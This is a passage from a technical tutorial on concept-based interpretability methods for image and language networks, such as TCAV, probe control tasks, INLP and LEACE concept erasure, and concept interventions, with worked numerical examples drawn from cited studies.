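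"Network Dissection" tested whether concepts match single filters better than random mixtures of filters. It applied a random rotation Q to the 256 activations z at each position of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which mixes the filters without losing information. After the rotation, 80 percent fewer distinct concepts had a detector, so concepts line up with single filters more often than chance would produce. This result depends on the choice of coordinates, but a linear concept model works equally well in either set, because weights Qw applied to Qz give the same score as w applied to z.

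### Combining filters

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, kept the masks and thresholds but gave each filter a weight. At each position, the predicted mask is

M(x; w) = σ( Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k] ),

where A_k(x) is the activation map, the bracket is 1 if the filter exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The model marks the concept wherever the result is above ½. During training, pixels of the concept count for more than pixels of the background, in proportion to how rare they are, since otherwise a model could do well on small objects by marking nothing. A second version decides only whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image. It uses the average of each activation map and adds a constant. Network Dissection is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

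On AlexNet, the combination of filters matched or beat the best single filter at marking 91.6 percent of concepts in the first layer and 75.7 percent in the fifth. For detection alone, the figures were 87.8 and 88.1 percent. Detection usually stopped improving at about 50 filters, though about 15 were enough for scenes. Filters also served several concepts. For example, one filter in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

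The single filter outperformed the combination mostly on concepts with few examples. In the fifth layer, the combination was worse at detecting 133 concepts, 103 of which had at most 20 positive training images. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to overfitting, and it is a reason to distrust a concept vector for one of Broden's rare classes.

In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues chose the best filter for a concept and scored it on the same images, which inflates its score. Fong and Vedaldi corrected this by choosing the filter on training images and scoring it on others. They also found that the best filter for "dog" or "train" often marked nothing in images that contained one. An IoU summed over the whole dataset does not show this, so the scores of individual images are worth checking too.

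### From a linear classifier to a CAV

TCAV needs only yes-or-no labels, which avoids the work of drawing masks and allows for concepts like "blurry" that have nothing to outline. Kim and colleagues trained a linear concept model to separate the activations of the positive examples from those of random images. The separation is imperfect in practice, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives 80 to 95 percent as the typical accuracy. The CAV is the model's weight vector scaled to a length of 1, and it is perpendicular to the decision boundary.

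If the negatives are random images, the CAV for "brown hair" will probably resemble the one for "black hair", because both separate hair from everything else. To make finer distinctions, Kim and colleagues trained relative CAVs, which use examples of one concept as the negatives for another.

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images each time, and kept a CAV only if the results of the later TCAV test were consistent. They also sorted new images by the cosine similarity between their activations and the CAV. The cosine of two vectors u and v,

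cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. The example images presumably contained many suits, and sorting is a cheap way to notice that.

This repetition takes a lot of computation. Testing 30 concepts in five layers against 500 random sets requires 75,000 classifiers. *FastCAV* (2025) offers a faster calculation to replace the usual support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the two groups. In its experiments, TCAV gave similar insights with either kind of vector. The speedup also made it practical to track CAVs through the layers of a ResNet-50 during training. A faster method doesn't fix a badly chosen example set, but it makes the controls easier to run.

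### Concepts that come in degrees

A beard can be short or long, and a yes-or-no label throws that away. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the classifier with a regression. If c_j is the measured degree of the concept in image j and z_j the activations, they looked for the vector v that minimises

Σ_j (c_j − v·z_j)².

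The vector points in the direction in which the measurement rises fastest. The analyst reports R² instead of accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in c that the regression accounts for, and it is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. As with classifiers, the analyst needs to compute it on held-out images, because a regression with more activations than images can fit any measurements exactly.

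Graziani and colleagues used a ResNet-101 that classified patches of tissue as tumour or not. The concepts were six measurements of cell nuclei, such as area and contrast, taken from 300 patches of breast tissue in which the nuclei had been outlined. The regression found four of the six in early layers. The exceptions were eccentricity (how elongated the nuclei are) and the Euler coefficient, a measure of shape that depends on the number of holes. For the Euler coefficient, R² averaged nearly zero and varied widely between reruns, and Graziani and colleagues concluded that its vectors might be random directions. A single run could have looked acceptable, so the variation between reruns is a useful warning sign.

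They first correlated each measurement with the network's output and reasoned that a layer should not encode a concept that doesn't correlate with the output. This reasoning is wrong in general, because Network A in the previous section encodes the beard perfectly even though its output doesn't depend on it.

### Concepts that no flat boundary separates

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect a flat boundary for a concept the network never had to predict. Their example is a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. If the four classes sit at the corners of a square, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1), a straight line can separate any one corner from the rest, so the network can tell the classes apart. A linear model of "striped" with bias b would need positive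 scores for tigers and zebras and negative scores for lions and cows. But the weights cancel when either pair of scores is added, so both sums equal 2b, which can't be both positive and negative. No straight line can therefore separate the striped animals from the others, even though the striped animals form two compact clusters.

Their alternative is to ask which examples are nearby. A kernel κ(z, z′) is a function that is large when two points are close together. With N positive and N negative examples, the concept density at z is

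ρ(z) = (1/N) Σ κ(z, z⁺_n) − (1/N) Σ κ(z, z⁻_n),

which is positive where positive examples are the denser group. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar train a support vector classifier with the same kernel, because it doesn't have to compare each new point with every example. The part of the latent space that it assigns to the concept is the concept activation region. With a kernel that depends only on distance, rotating the latent space changes nothing.

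"Concept Activation Regions" compares regions with CAVs on handwritten digits, heartbeats and photographs of birds, training on 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept and testing on 100 new ones. The regions were more accurate, especially in the later layers. The paper attributes this to layer size, since flat boundaries are easier to find in the wide early layers. Layer size explains how well a linear model fits its training examples, but does not by itself explain how accurate the model is on new ones.

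They also measured the share of a class's images that fall into a concept's region. This share correlated with the true share of images showing the concept at 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 on the three datasets, against 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for the TCAV score. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first measure estimates the true share, while TCAV measures how the output responds to the concept, which may have little to do with how common the concept is.

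A region is more accurate but has no single direction, so the analyst has no CAV to compare with other concepts or to move along. A flexible concept model can also compute the concept from activations that contain it only in scattered form, which makes it harder to attribute a high score to the network.

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, also use linear models but train a separate one for each image. Using the image's mask, they find the Net2Vec-style weight vector that best separates the concept from the background. A hundred images of cars give a hundred vectors, and the analyst studies how these are distributed. Clusters indicate sub-concepts, such as nearby and distant cars. Where the vectors of two concepts mix, the network may confuse the concepts, as happened with "car", "bus" and "truck" in an early layer of the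 object detector DETR. Isolated vectors point to unusual images.

A single vector for all images hides this structure. They report that even training on only 50 to 100 images averages out the smaller sub-concepts. They found sub-concepts and overlaps in six networks, including vision transformers, so the problem also affects newer designs. A global CAV is still simpler for testing whether a network encodes a concept, but local embeddings are more useful for finding out why a CAV performs worse than expected.

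### How much of the accuracy belongs to the network

Suppose a concept model detects beards in held-out portraits with 92 percent accuracy. The layer then encodes beards in the sense used here, but this accuracy doesn't establish that the network learned anything about beards. Three controls help test whether it did. The figures in this table are invented.

| Concept model trained on | Labels | Held-out accuracy |
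|---|---|---|
| Activations of the trained network | beard | 92% |
| Activations of an untrained network | beard | 88% |
| Raw pixels | beard | 84% |
| Activations of the trained network | one random label per person | 58% |

The untrained network has the same architecture with random weights. Its activations still depend on the picture, and a dark area around the mouth will change many of them. Here they are enough for 88 percent accuracy, compared with 92 percent for the trained network. Training therefore adds 4 points, which removes a third of the errors, from 12 percent to 8. The 92 percent figure alone makes the effect of training look larger than it is.

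A four-point difference in accuracy can also be noise. If each accuracy is measured on its own set of 200 portraits, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. With 2,000 portraits in each set, the standard error falls to about 1 point, which makes a four-point difference convincing.

"Untrained" is ambiguous for a network that has been trained twice, like those of Tokas and colleagues. Comparing the final network with a randomly initialized one shows the combined effect of both training stages. To find out what learning to predict "male" added, the analyst has to compare the final network with the general network that existed after the first stage.

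A linear classifier on the raw pixels shows how much of the task can be done without the network. The activations can't contain more information about the beard than the portrait does, because the network computes them from the portrait, but a layer can make that information easier for a linear classifier to use. In the table, using activations from the network with random weights adds 4 points over the pixels, and training the network adds another 4.

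This control matters most when the concept is a simple function of the inputs. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths among 171,942 men with prostate cancer, then tested whether it had discovered the grades, from 1 to 5, that doctors use. A linear concept model found each grade with 90 to 100 percent accuracy, and they concluded that the network had identified the grades implicitly. But the grade can be calculated from two Gleason scores that were among the network's inputs. Without the accuracy of a classifier trained on the inputs, we can't tell how much the network contributed to the concept model's accuracy.

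The random labels come from research on language. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might succeed by memorising. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains the danger with the word "walk", which a probe can learn to call a verb without any information about its role in the sentence. The difference between the two accuracies is the selectivity:

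selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective, which supports preferring linear concept models.

With images, this works only if the random labels follow something that recurs across them. If every portrait gets its own coin toss, accuracy on new portraits is 50 percent whatever the concept model does, because their labels are unrelated to those in the training set. CelebA has about twenty portraits per person, so the analyst can toss one coin per person and use different portraits of the same people for training and testing. In the table this gives 58 percent accuracy and a selectivity of 34 points. The 8 points above chance mean that the concept model can recognise people to some extent. Since a man who wears a beard in one portrait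 probably wears one in the next, the beard model could predict beards partly by recognising people. Testing it only on people absent from its training set removes that shortcut.

A recent experiment on language models uses the same idea. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether activations taken from a chain of reasoning will work when transplanted. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well using only the position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. The probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An analyst with medical images from several hospitals could likewise shuffle the labels within each hospital.

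For graded concepts, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a version based on errors: 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task). The control task uses shuffled measurements, and its error is the average over ten training runs of the probe. If the error is 4 on the real measurements and 10 on the shuffled ones, the result is 0.6.

How to interpret selectivity is disputed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats a high value as a sign that the representation encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a low value that is harder to interpret. One kind of probe reached 74.48 percent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its result on the real ones. This made it look the least selective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the control labels depend on the word's identity,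 which the activations encode. The same applies to control labels that depend on who is in a portrait. Low selectivity shows that the activations contain information the concept model could use as a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the model used it.

### Signs that the direction is not the concept

A CAV can pass all these controls and still represent something other than the concept it is named after. Nicolson and colleagues studied how this happens, partly with Elements, a set of artificial images in which they controlled the colour, shape, texture and position of every object.

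They first compared CAVs from different layers. In general, a step along the beard vector in an early layer cannot have the same result as a step along the beard vector in a later one. Many networks apply ReLU between layers, which sets negative numbers to 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the result by 1, while adding 1 to an activation of −3 changes nothing, so no fixed step in the later layer matches both cases. In a ResNet-50, the CAVs for "striped" in neighbouring layers agreed better than random vectors did, but not fully.

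Layers with equally accurate concept models can lead to different conclusions. Nicolson and colleagues could read "striped" with over 96 percent accuracy from every layer they tested, yet small steps along the CAV raised the score for "tiger" only in the penultimate layer and had no clear effect in earlier ones. For 14 percent of the combinations of concept and class in this network, and 23 percent in Elements, the results from at least a quarter of the layers contradicted those from the rest. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, and they recommend computing CAVs for several layers. Any report of a result from a single layer should at least include which layer was used.

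Entanglement means that a CAV for one concept also responds to another. Nicolson and colleagues trained three networks on different versions of Elements. When colour and shape were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles were red, the two vectors were slightly similar. When all triangles were also red, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for mutually exclusive colours had negative similarity, so the vector for "red" partly represented "not blue".

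A TCAV score can be high even for a concept the network hardly uses. The second network had to find striped triangles of any colour and found all 2,374 in its test images, so it can hardly have relied on red, yet the TCAV score for "red" was high. To spot this problem, the analyst can compute the cosine similarity between the CAVs of concepts that may be related, such as "beard", "square jaw" and "short hair" in the face classifier. A high value doesn't show whether the network or the example images link the two concepts. To find out, the analyst can retrain the "beard" CAV with clean-shaven, square-jawed men as negatives and see whether its similarity to the "square jaw" CAV falls.

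The cosine also depends on the kind of label. In Net2Vec, the nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" and "horse" when the weights were learned from masks, but "muzzle" and "paw" when they were learned from yes-or-no labels.

Position is easier to check. If the analyst has kept the whole grid, the CAV has one weight for each row i, column j and filter d, and the size of its weights at each position is

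s(i, j) = √( Σ_d w_ijd² ).

A map of s shows which parts of the picture the CAV depends on. Nicolson and colleagues made such maps for a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The vectors for medical concepts depended mostly on the centre, where the lesion is, as they should. The vector for "dark borders" depended mostly on the top edge, although a border can be on any side. Randomly flipping the example images made the concept model for "dark borders" more accurate but barely changed the map, which suggests that the network itself treats the edges differently.

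Reliance on the background is harder to see, because a global CAV averages over many scenes. If most of the example cars are on roads, a concept model can succeed by detecting asphalt, and a held-out set from the same source won't reveal this. Testing on cars in a field or a showroom would, and analysts should report accuracy on those images separately. Local concept embeddings offer another check, since each vector separates one car from its own surroundings. If the vectors cluster by type of surroundings, the concept labeled "car" includes some of the background.

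The melanoma study also shows how much depends on the negative examples. The concept models for medical concepts reached only 50 to 65 percent with random images as negatives, and 60 to 75 percent with images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. But with the expert-labelled negatives, "regular vascular structures" was most similar to its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", probably because the two shared the same negatives. Nicolson and colleagues decided that neither set of CAVs was fit for use. Worryingly, the TCAV scores for many of these concepts still agreed across layers and looked much the same with either set of negatives, so consistent results didn't mean that the vectors represented the right concepts.

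A direct test is to train the CAV again on other examples. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025), which uses chest X-rays, compares each concept vector with random vectors, with vectors from other batches of the same dataset, and with vectors from a different dataset. Two random vectors in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so even 0.2 would be above chance, though far too low for two vectors meant to represent the same concept. If vectors from different batches agree but vectors from different datasets don't, the concept vector probably reflects how one of the datasets was collected.

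## Testing whether the network uses the concept, with white-box access

A concept model that detects beards from the face classifier's activations shows that the activations contain this information, but the classifier may not use it. Language model researchers have studied this problem closely, partly because they can build training data in which a property is useless for the task.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.79 percent, against 82.93 percent when the network had learned from equally many ordinary sentence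 pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent. They repeated the comparison for other networks and for two more properties, whether the subject was singular or plural and whether the object was. In all twelve comparisons, making the property useless in training lowered the probe's accuracy by less than 3 points.

Much of the information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier training had produced for each word. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.48 to 61.40 percent for the same type of network. A face classifier built on a general image network also contains information left over from earlier training. To find out whether the classifier uses that information, the analyst has to study h, the part of the network that turns activations into an answer.

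### The TCAV score

TCAV measures how the answer responds to a tiny step along the CAV. Let v be the CAV, and let h_k(z) be the network's score for class k before it converts the scores into probabilities. For an image x with activations z, the derivative along the CAV is

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h_k(z + εv) − h_k(z)] / ε = ∇h_k(z) · v.

It is positive if a small step towards the concept raises the score for the class. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this happens:

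TCAV = (images of class k with S(x) > 0) / (all images of class k).

Suppose a layer has two activations, a1 and a2, and the rest of the network multiplies them, so that h(a) = a1 · a2. If the CAV is (0, 1), a step of ε along it raises a2 by ε and changes the output by a1 · ε, so the derivative is a1. For five images with a1 = 2, 1, −1, 3 and 0.5, four of the derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.8. If every a1 were a hundredth as large, the same step would change the output a hundredth as much, but the score would still be 0.8 because it depends only on the signs of the derivatives.

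The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, not their sizes, and this matters most near the output. When only a linear layer follows, as after the last 512 activations of ResNet-18, the gradient is the same for every image. All the derivatives then have the same sign, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, however weak the concept's influence is.

Kim and colleagues mention that one could also consider the size of the derivatives. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) defines a magnitude score, the average derivative over the images that the network assigns to the class. In the example, this score is 1.1 before the activations shrink and 0.011 after. An average can also mislead, since four derivatives of 0.1 and one of −10 average −1.92 even though the concept raises the class score in four of the five images. It is best to report both numbers.

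To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed CAVs for "dotted" that had given high scores for zebras.

The test is weaker than it looks because even a small deviation from 0.5 can be significant. If the 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average has a standard error of about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 is highly significant. The runs also share the same positive examples. If the analyst presents 30 random images as a concept, all 500 CAVs depend on those images, so their scores may lie consistently above 0.5 even though the concept is meaningless. A better baseline is a collection of such fake concepts, each with its own random images, and the real concept should stand out from them. *Making Corgis Important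 for Honeycomb Classification* takes a step in this direction by comparing the concept's magnitude score with the score for random images.

Even so, TCAV can generate useful hypotheses. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the TCAV score was fairly high for a kind of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight.

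### Larger steps along the CAV

An analyst who can edit activations can measure how much the output actually changes, h(z + tv) − h(z), for a step of any length t. A sensible length is the distance between the two groups' averages along v. If v·z averages 5 for bearded portraits and 1 for clean-shaven ones, a step of 4 takes a typical clean-shaven portrait to the bearded average. Suppose the output contains the term max(0, v·z − 3). Its derivative is zero at the clean-shaven average, so TCAV would detect no effect there, but the step of 4 raises the output by 2.

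Choosing the step this way also makes layers easier to compare, since a step of length 1 may be very small in one layer and very large in another. The analyst should also take steps of the same length in random directions, because almost any large edit changes the answer somewhat.

### Erasing a concept

Instead of adding a concept, the analyst can delete it and see what the network can no longer do. For a single direction v of length 1, deletion is a projection:

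z′ = z − (v·z)v.

Afterwards v·z′ is 0 for every input, so v no longer distinguishes bearded from clean-shaven portraits. A newly trained concept model may still find another direction that does. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains a linear concept model, projects out what the model relies on, and repeats this on the remainder until a new model does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

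In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to erase a linguistic property from the 768-dimensional last layer of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the experiment below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it was right about 94 percent of the time before any erasure.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
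|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.34% | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Type of named entity | 93.53% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.00% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |

The start of a phrase is easy to read from the activations, but erasing it does no harm, so BERT doesn't seem to need it at this point. Erasing parts of speech lowers accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowers it by fewer than 5, which is good evidence that BERT uses them. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical dependency as important, but the evidence for that is weaker, because INLP removed nearly the whole layer and random deletion did almost as much damage.

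In a second control, they gave BERT the true label back and retrained the layers after the erasure. Accuracy recovered to 97.26 percent for parts of speech but only to 73.78 percent for dependency, so erasing dependency information had removed other information too. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from erasure, though six cases were enough to detect only a very strong correlation.

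An average can hide large differences between groups of inputs. When BERT predicted hidden words, erasing part-of-speech information cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.29 to 16.64 percent, but on nouns only from 42.91 to 34.26 percent. An analyst of the face classifier should likewise look at groups of portraits separately, since beards may matter only for faces that are otherwise ambiguous.

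If erasure has no effect, the network may still use the concept. INLP removes only what a linear model can read, and later layers can make the remaining information linearly readable again. After Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points in accuracy. The result also depends on the inputs. When the words were hidden, erasing the ends of phrases did lower BERT's accuracy slightly, by 1.5 points compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions.

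INLP also removes more than it needs to. A newer method, LEACE, makes the smallest change that leaves the activations with zero covariance with the concept label. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use LEACE on image networks in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, and note that it provably prevents every linear classifier from detecting the concept. For a yes-or-no concept such as having a beard, zero covariance means that bearded and clean-shaven portraits have the same average activations, and removing a single direction is enough to achieve this.

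*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the BERT experiments with INLP, LEACE and mean projection, which removes the differences between the groups' average activations. All three reduced probe accuracy to roughly chance, but INLP changed BERT's behaviour much more. Some of the damage in the original experiments therefore probably came from removing the surplus directions.

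Like INLP, LEACE removes only linear information about a concept. In the earlier example with four animals at the corners of a square, the striped animals and the plain ones have the same average position, (0, 0). So LEACE would leave their activations unchanged, and a nonlinear h could still use stripes.

### Erasure that removes other concepts

Network B, from the example of two networks that no query can tell apart, stores x1 in both hidden units and ignores x2, the beard. But if x2 equals x1 in 90 percent of the examples, both units correlate with x2, and erasing x2 with LEACE removes the direction (1, 1). The activations become (0, 0) for every input, and the output is always 0. From this result, an analyst would wrongly conclude that the network depends entirely on beards.

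Returning the label exposes this mistake. A retrained output layer that receives the true value of x2 is right only 90 percent of the time, while the original network always outputs x1. Better still, the analyst can choose examples in which the two properties are independent, so that the covariance is zero and LEACE changes nothing.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the problem remains even when the layer has a clean, separate feature for the concept. Suppose a layer has an activation m for a square jaw and an activation p for a beard, and p alone separates the bearded and clean-shaven examples perfectly. If the bearded and clean-shaven examples nearest the boundary lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the gap between them is 2 along p but 2.83 along the diagonal. A support vector machine therefore tilts towards the diagonal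 and uses the jaw as well, although this doesn't improve its accuracy.

Now let the classifier use only the jaw, h = m, and let the concept model have the tilted direction (0.6, 0.8). Projecting it out turns the first activation into

m′ = 0.64m − 0.48p.

For a square-jawed man with m = 1, the erasure changes the output from 1 to −0.32 if p = 2, and from 1 to 1.6 if p = −2. The output now depends on the beard, which the classifier had ignored. A fall in accuracy after such an erasure therefore doesn't show that the original network used the concept. In experiments on four datasets, applying INLP to classifiers that didn't use a concept either made them use it or made them less accurate. Further rounds of INLP can't undo the mixing, and enough of them can remove all the information in the layer.

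Returning the label does not expose the error here. Since p is always 2 or −2, a layer given the beard label can compute m exactly from what remains, and the accuracy recovers. Elazar and colleagues warned that their classifiers may rely on features that merely correlate with a property, and that causal interpretations need caution. In this example, changing the training examples again fixes the problem. If clean-shaven men with square jaws and bearded men without them are equally close to the boundary, the widest gap runs along p alone.

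As another safeguard, Canizales and colleagues propose holding the scores of other named concepts constant during the erasure. Suppose the CAVs are (1, 0) for "beard" and (0.6, 0.8) for "square jaw", and a portrait has activations (2, 1). Simple projection gives (0, 1), which also lowers the jaw score from 2 to 0.8. Their method gives (0, 2.5), which lowers the beard score to 0 and keeps the jaw score at 2. However, this edit is larger, and the method protects only the named concepts.

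### Several concepts at once

A network may have several concepts that can stand in for one another, and tests of single concepts can miss all of them. Completeness, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures how far a whole set of concepts accounts for the network's answers. The analyst keeps only the concept scores v1·z, …, vm·z, trains a small network to rebuild the activations from them, and passes the rebuilt activations to the original h:

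completeness = (accuracy with rebuilt activations − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

If the face classifier is right 95 percent of the time with its original activations and 86 percent with the rebuilt ones, and chance is 50 percent, completeness is (86 − 50)/(95 − 50) = 0.8.

ConceptSHAP divides this value among the concepts, giving each its Shapley value, an idea from game theory. The analyst adds the concepts one by one, records how much each addition raises completeness, and averages over all orders. Suppose completeness is 0.5 with "beard" alone, 0.6 with "square jaw" alone, and 0.7 with both. The beard adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its share is 0.3, and the jaw's is 0.4. Ten concepts have 1,024 subsets to evaluate, so in practice the analyst samples some of them.

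A high completeness score doesn't prove that the network uses the concept. Network A has hidden units (x1, x2), but its output is x1 alone. If x2 equals x1 in 90 percent of inputs, x2 predicts x1 with 90 percent accuracy, and the completeness of x2 is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A large set of concepts can also look complete just because of its size, since any 512 independent directions are enough to rebuild 512 activations. The analyst should therefore compare the set with an equally large set of random directions.

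Canizales and colleagues look for minimal sets of concepts instead of shares. A concept-based abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the prediction when the analyst erases every other concept in a fixed vocabulary. A concept-based contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. A set is minimal if no concept can be left out of it, so an image may have many minimal sets of different sizes.

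A classifier might answer "male" whenever it finds at least two of "beard", "square jaw" and "short hair". If a portrait shows all three, erasing any one leaves the answer unchanged, so an analyst who tested the concepts one at a time would report that none of them matters. The minimal sets show that the concepts are redundant, since any two are enough to keep the answer and erasing any two changes it.

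Canizales and colleagues used vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts, which makes checking every combination impossible. They assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original one, so a single run of h is enough to check a set. An appendix gives empirical support for this assumption, but the assumption can fail. For example, if earrings count against "male", restoring them could change a prediction of "male" that was based on the beard.

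They took the concept vectors from CLIP's encoding of captions and learned linear maps from the target network's activations to CLIP's latent space and back. In some of their examples, "harbour" was sufficient for images of ships and "forest" was sufficient for images of deer. This suggests that the networks rely on the surroundings, though that conclusion depends on CLIP's vectors and the maps being accurate.

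The number of contrastive sets found depends heavily on the erasure method. For correctly classified cars in a ResNet-18, the same search algorithm found an average of about 1,602 sets per image with the paper's own erasure method, 167 with LEACE, and 56 with SPLiCE, which rebuilds the activations from a few concepts. The searches ran under time limits, so none of these counts is complete. Counting how often each set recurs across images makes the results manageable, and a few short sets covered most images.

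SPLiCE also often changed the predictions of another network, VGG19, when it rebuilt the activations without erasing any concept. An analyst should always run the editing procedure without an edit first, to check that the prediction stays the same.

OPTIMUS, which works with single units instead of named concepts, replaces erasure with a proof. Hoarau and colleagues fix some of the last activations at their actual values, let all the others take their worst possible values between 0 and 1, and check that the prediction stays the same. Suppose the log-odds are 3a1 + a2 − 2a3 − 0.5 and a1 = 0.9. The worst case for the other two is a2 = 0 and a3 = 1, which gives 2.7 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.2. This is still positive, so a1 alone guarantees the prediction. Erasure would test only one replacement value for each concept. But the proof also covers combinations of activations that no image produces, so it may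 require more units than the prediction needs in practice.

### Correcting a concept inside a finished network

A radiologist may see fluid in an X-ray that the network has missed. With only query access, she would have to alter the picture to convey this. With white-box access, she can correct the concept in the activations and leave the picture alone. Laguna and colleagues developed a way of doing this with a small set of labelled examples. They train a concept model q to predict the concepts from the activations z. For a given image and the desired concept values c′, they then look for new activations z′ that minimise

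λ · L(q(z′), c′) + ‖z′ − z‖,

where L measures how far the concept model's predictions are from c′, and λ sets how much agreement matters compared with staying close to the original. Finally they pass z′ to h and record the new answer. For one linear concept model with weights w, the nearest activations with a chosen concept score s* are

z′ = z + ((s* − s)/‖w‖²)w,

where s is the current score, so the correction is a step along the CAV. With several concepts, it combines their CAVs.

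Laguna and colleagues define a network's "intervenability" as the average fall in its error after such corrections. Correcting the attributes improved an ordinary network's predictions on a set of 37,322 animal photographs with 85 attributes, but correcting the concepts didn't improve predictions on chest X-rays. The X-ray concepts were 13 findings, such as fractures and fluid, and the task was to predict whether there was any finding at all, so correct concepts should have helped a great deal.

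Laguna and colleagues suggest that the X-ray network may not rely strongly on these findings, but poor concept models could also explain the result. The concept models ranked an image with the concept above one without it 99% of the time for the animals but only 74% of the time for the X-rays. If a concept model has the wrong direction, moving along it doesn't test whether the network uses the concept, so a null result from an edit is informative only when the concept model is accurate.

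Intervenability also differs from use. A network that wrongly treats beards as evidence against "male" uses the concept, but it would make more errors after a correction, so its intervenability would be negative. To test for use, the analyst should record how much the answer changes as well as whether it improves.

To make corrections more effective, Laguna and colleagues retrained h on the labelled examples and left the earlier layers unchanged. Corrections then worked on the X-rays too, and 50 labelled examples were enough for corrections to have a substantial effect in an experiment on artificial data. Retraining h is useful for repairing a network, but the retrained h may rely on concepts that the original h ignored, so its behaviour is not evidence about the original.

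### Activations that no image produces

Any edit can push the activations into regions that real images never reach. Laguna and colleagues plotted the activations for their artificial data along the two directions of greatest variation. With λ = 0.2 the edited activations mostly stayed near the originals, but with λ = 0.4 many lay outside the normal range. The main experiments used λ = 0.8, and larger values made the corrections more effective. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how h responds to inputs it was never trained on.

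They advise a smaller λ where plausible activations matter. An implausible edit may be acceptable for repair if it reliably produces the right answer, but in analysis it is weak evidence of how the network handles real portraits.

Some signs that an edit has produced unrealistic activations are easy to check. The last 512 activations of ResNet-18 are averages of ReLU outputs, so if an edit makes one negative, no image could have produced it. The analyst can also measure how far the edited activations are from those of the nearest real image, and plot the change in the answer against the size of the edit. If the answer changes only after the edit has left the normal range, the result is weak evidence that the network uses the concept.

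An edit can also change the output through activations that the concept doesn't normally affect. Suppose a layer has three activations and the output is a2 + a3. The first, a1, is 1 for bearded portraits and −1 for clean-shaven ones, but it doesn't affect the output. The second, a2, is 0 for every portrait, and the third, a3, depends on the jaw. The direction (1, 1, 0) separates the two groups perfectly because a1 does. To give a clean-shaven portrait (−1, 0, a3) the bearded score along this direction, the analyst moves it to (0, 1, a3), and the output rises by 1. This increase comes entirely from changing a2, which is 0 with or without a beard, so the analyst would be wrong to conclude from it that the network uses beards.

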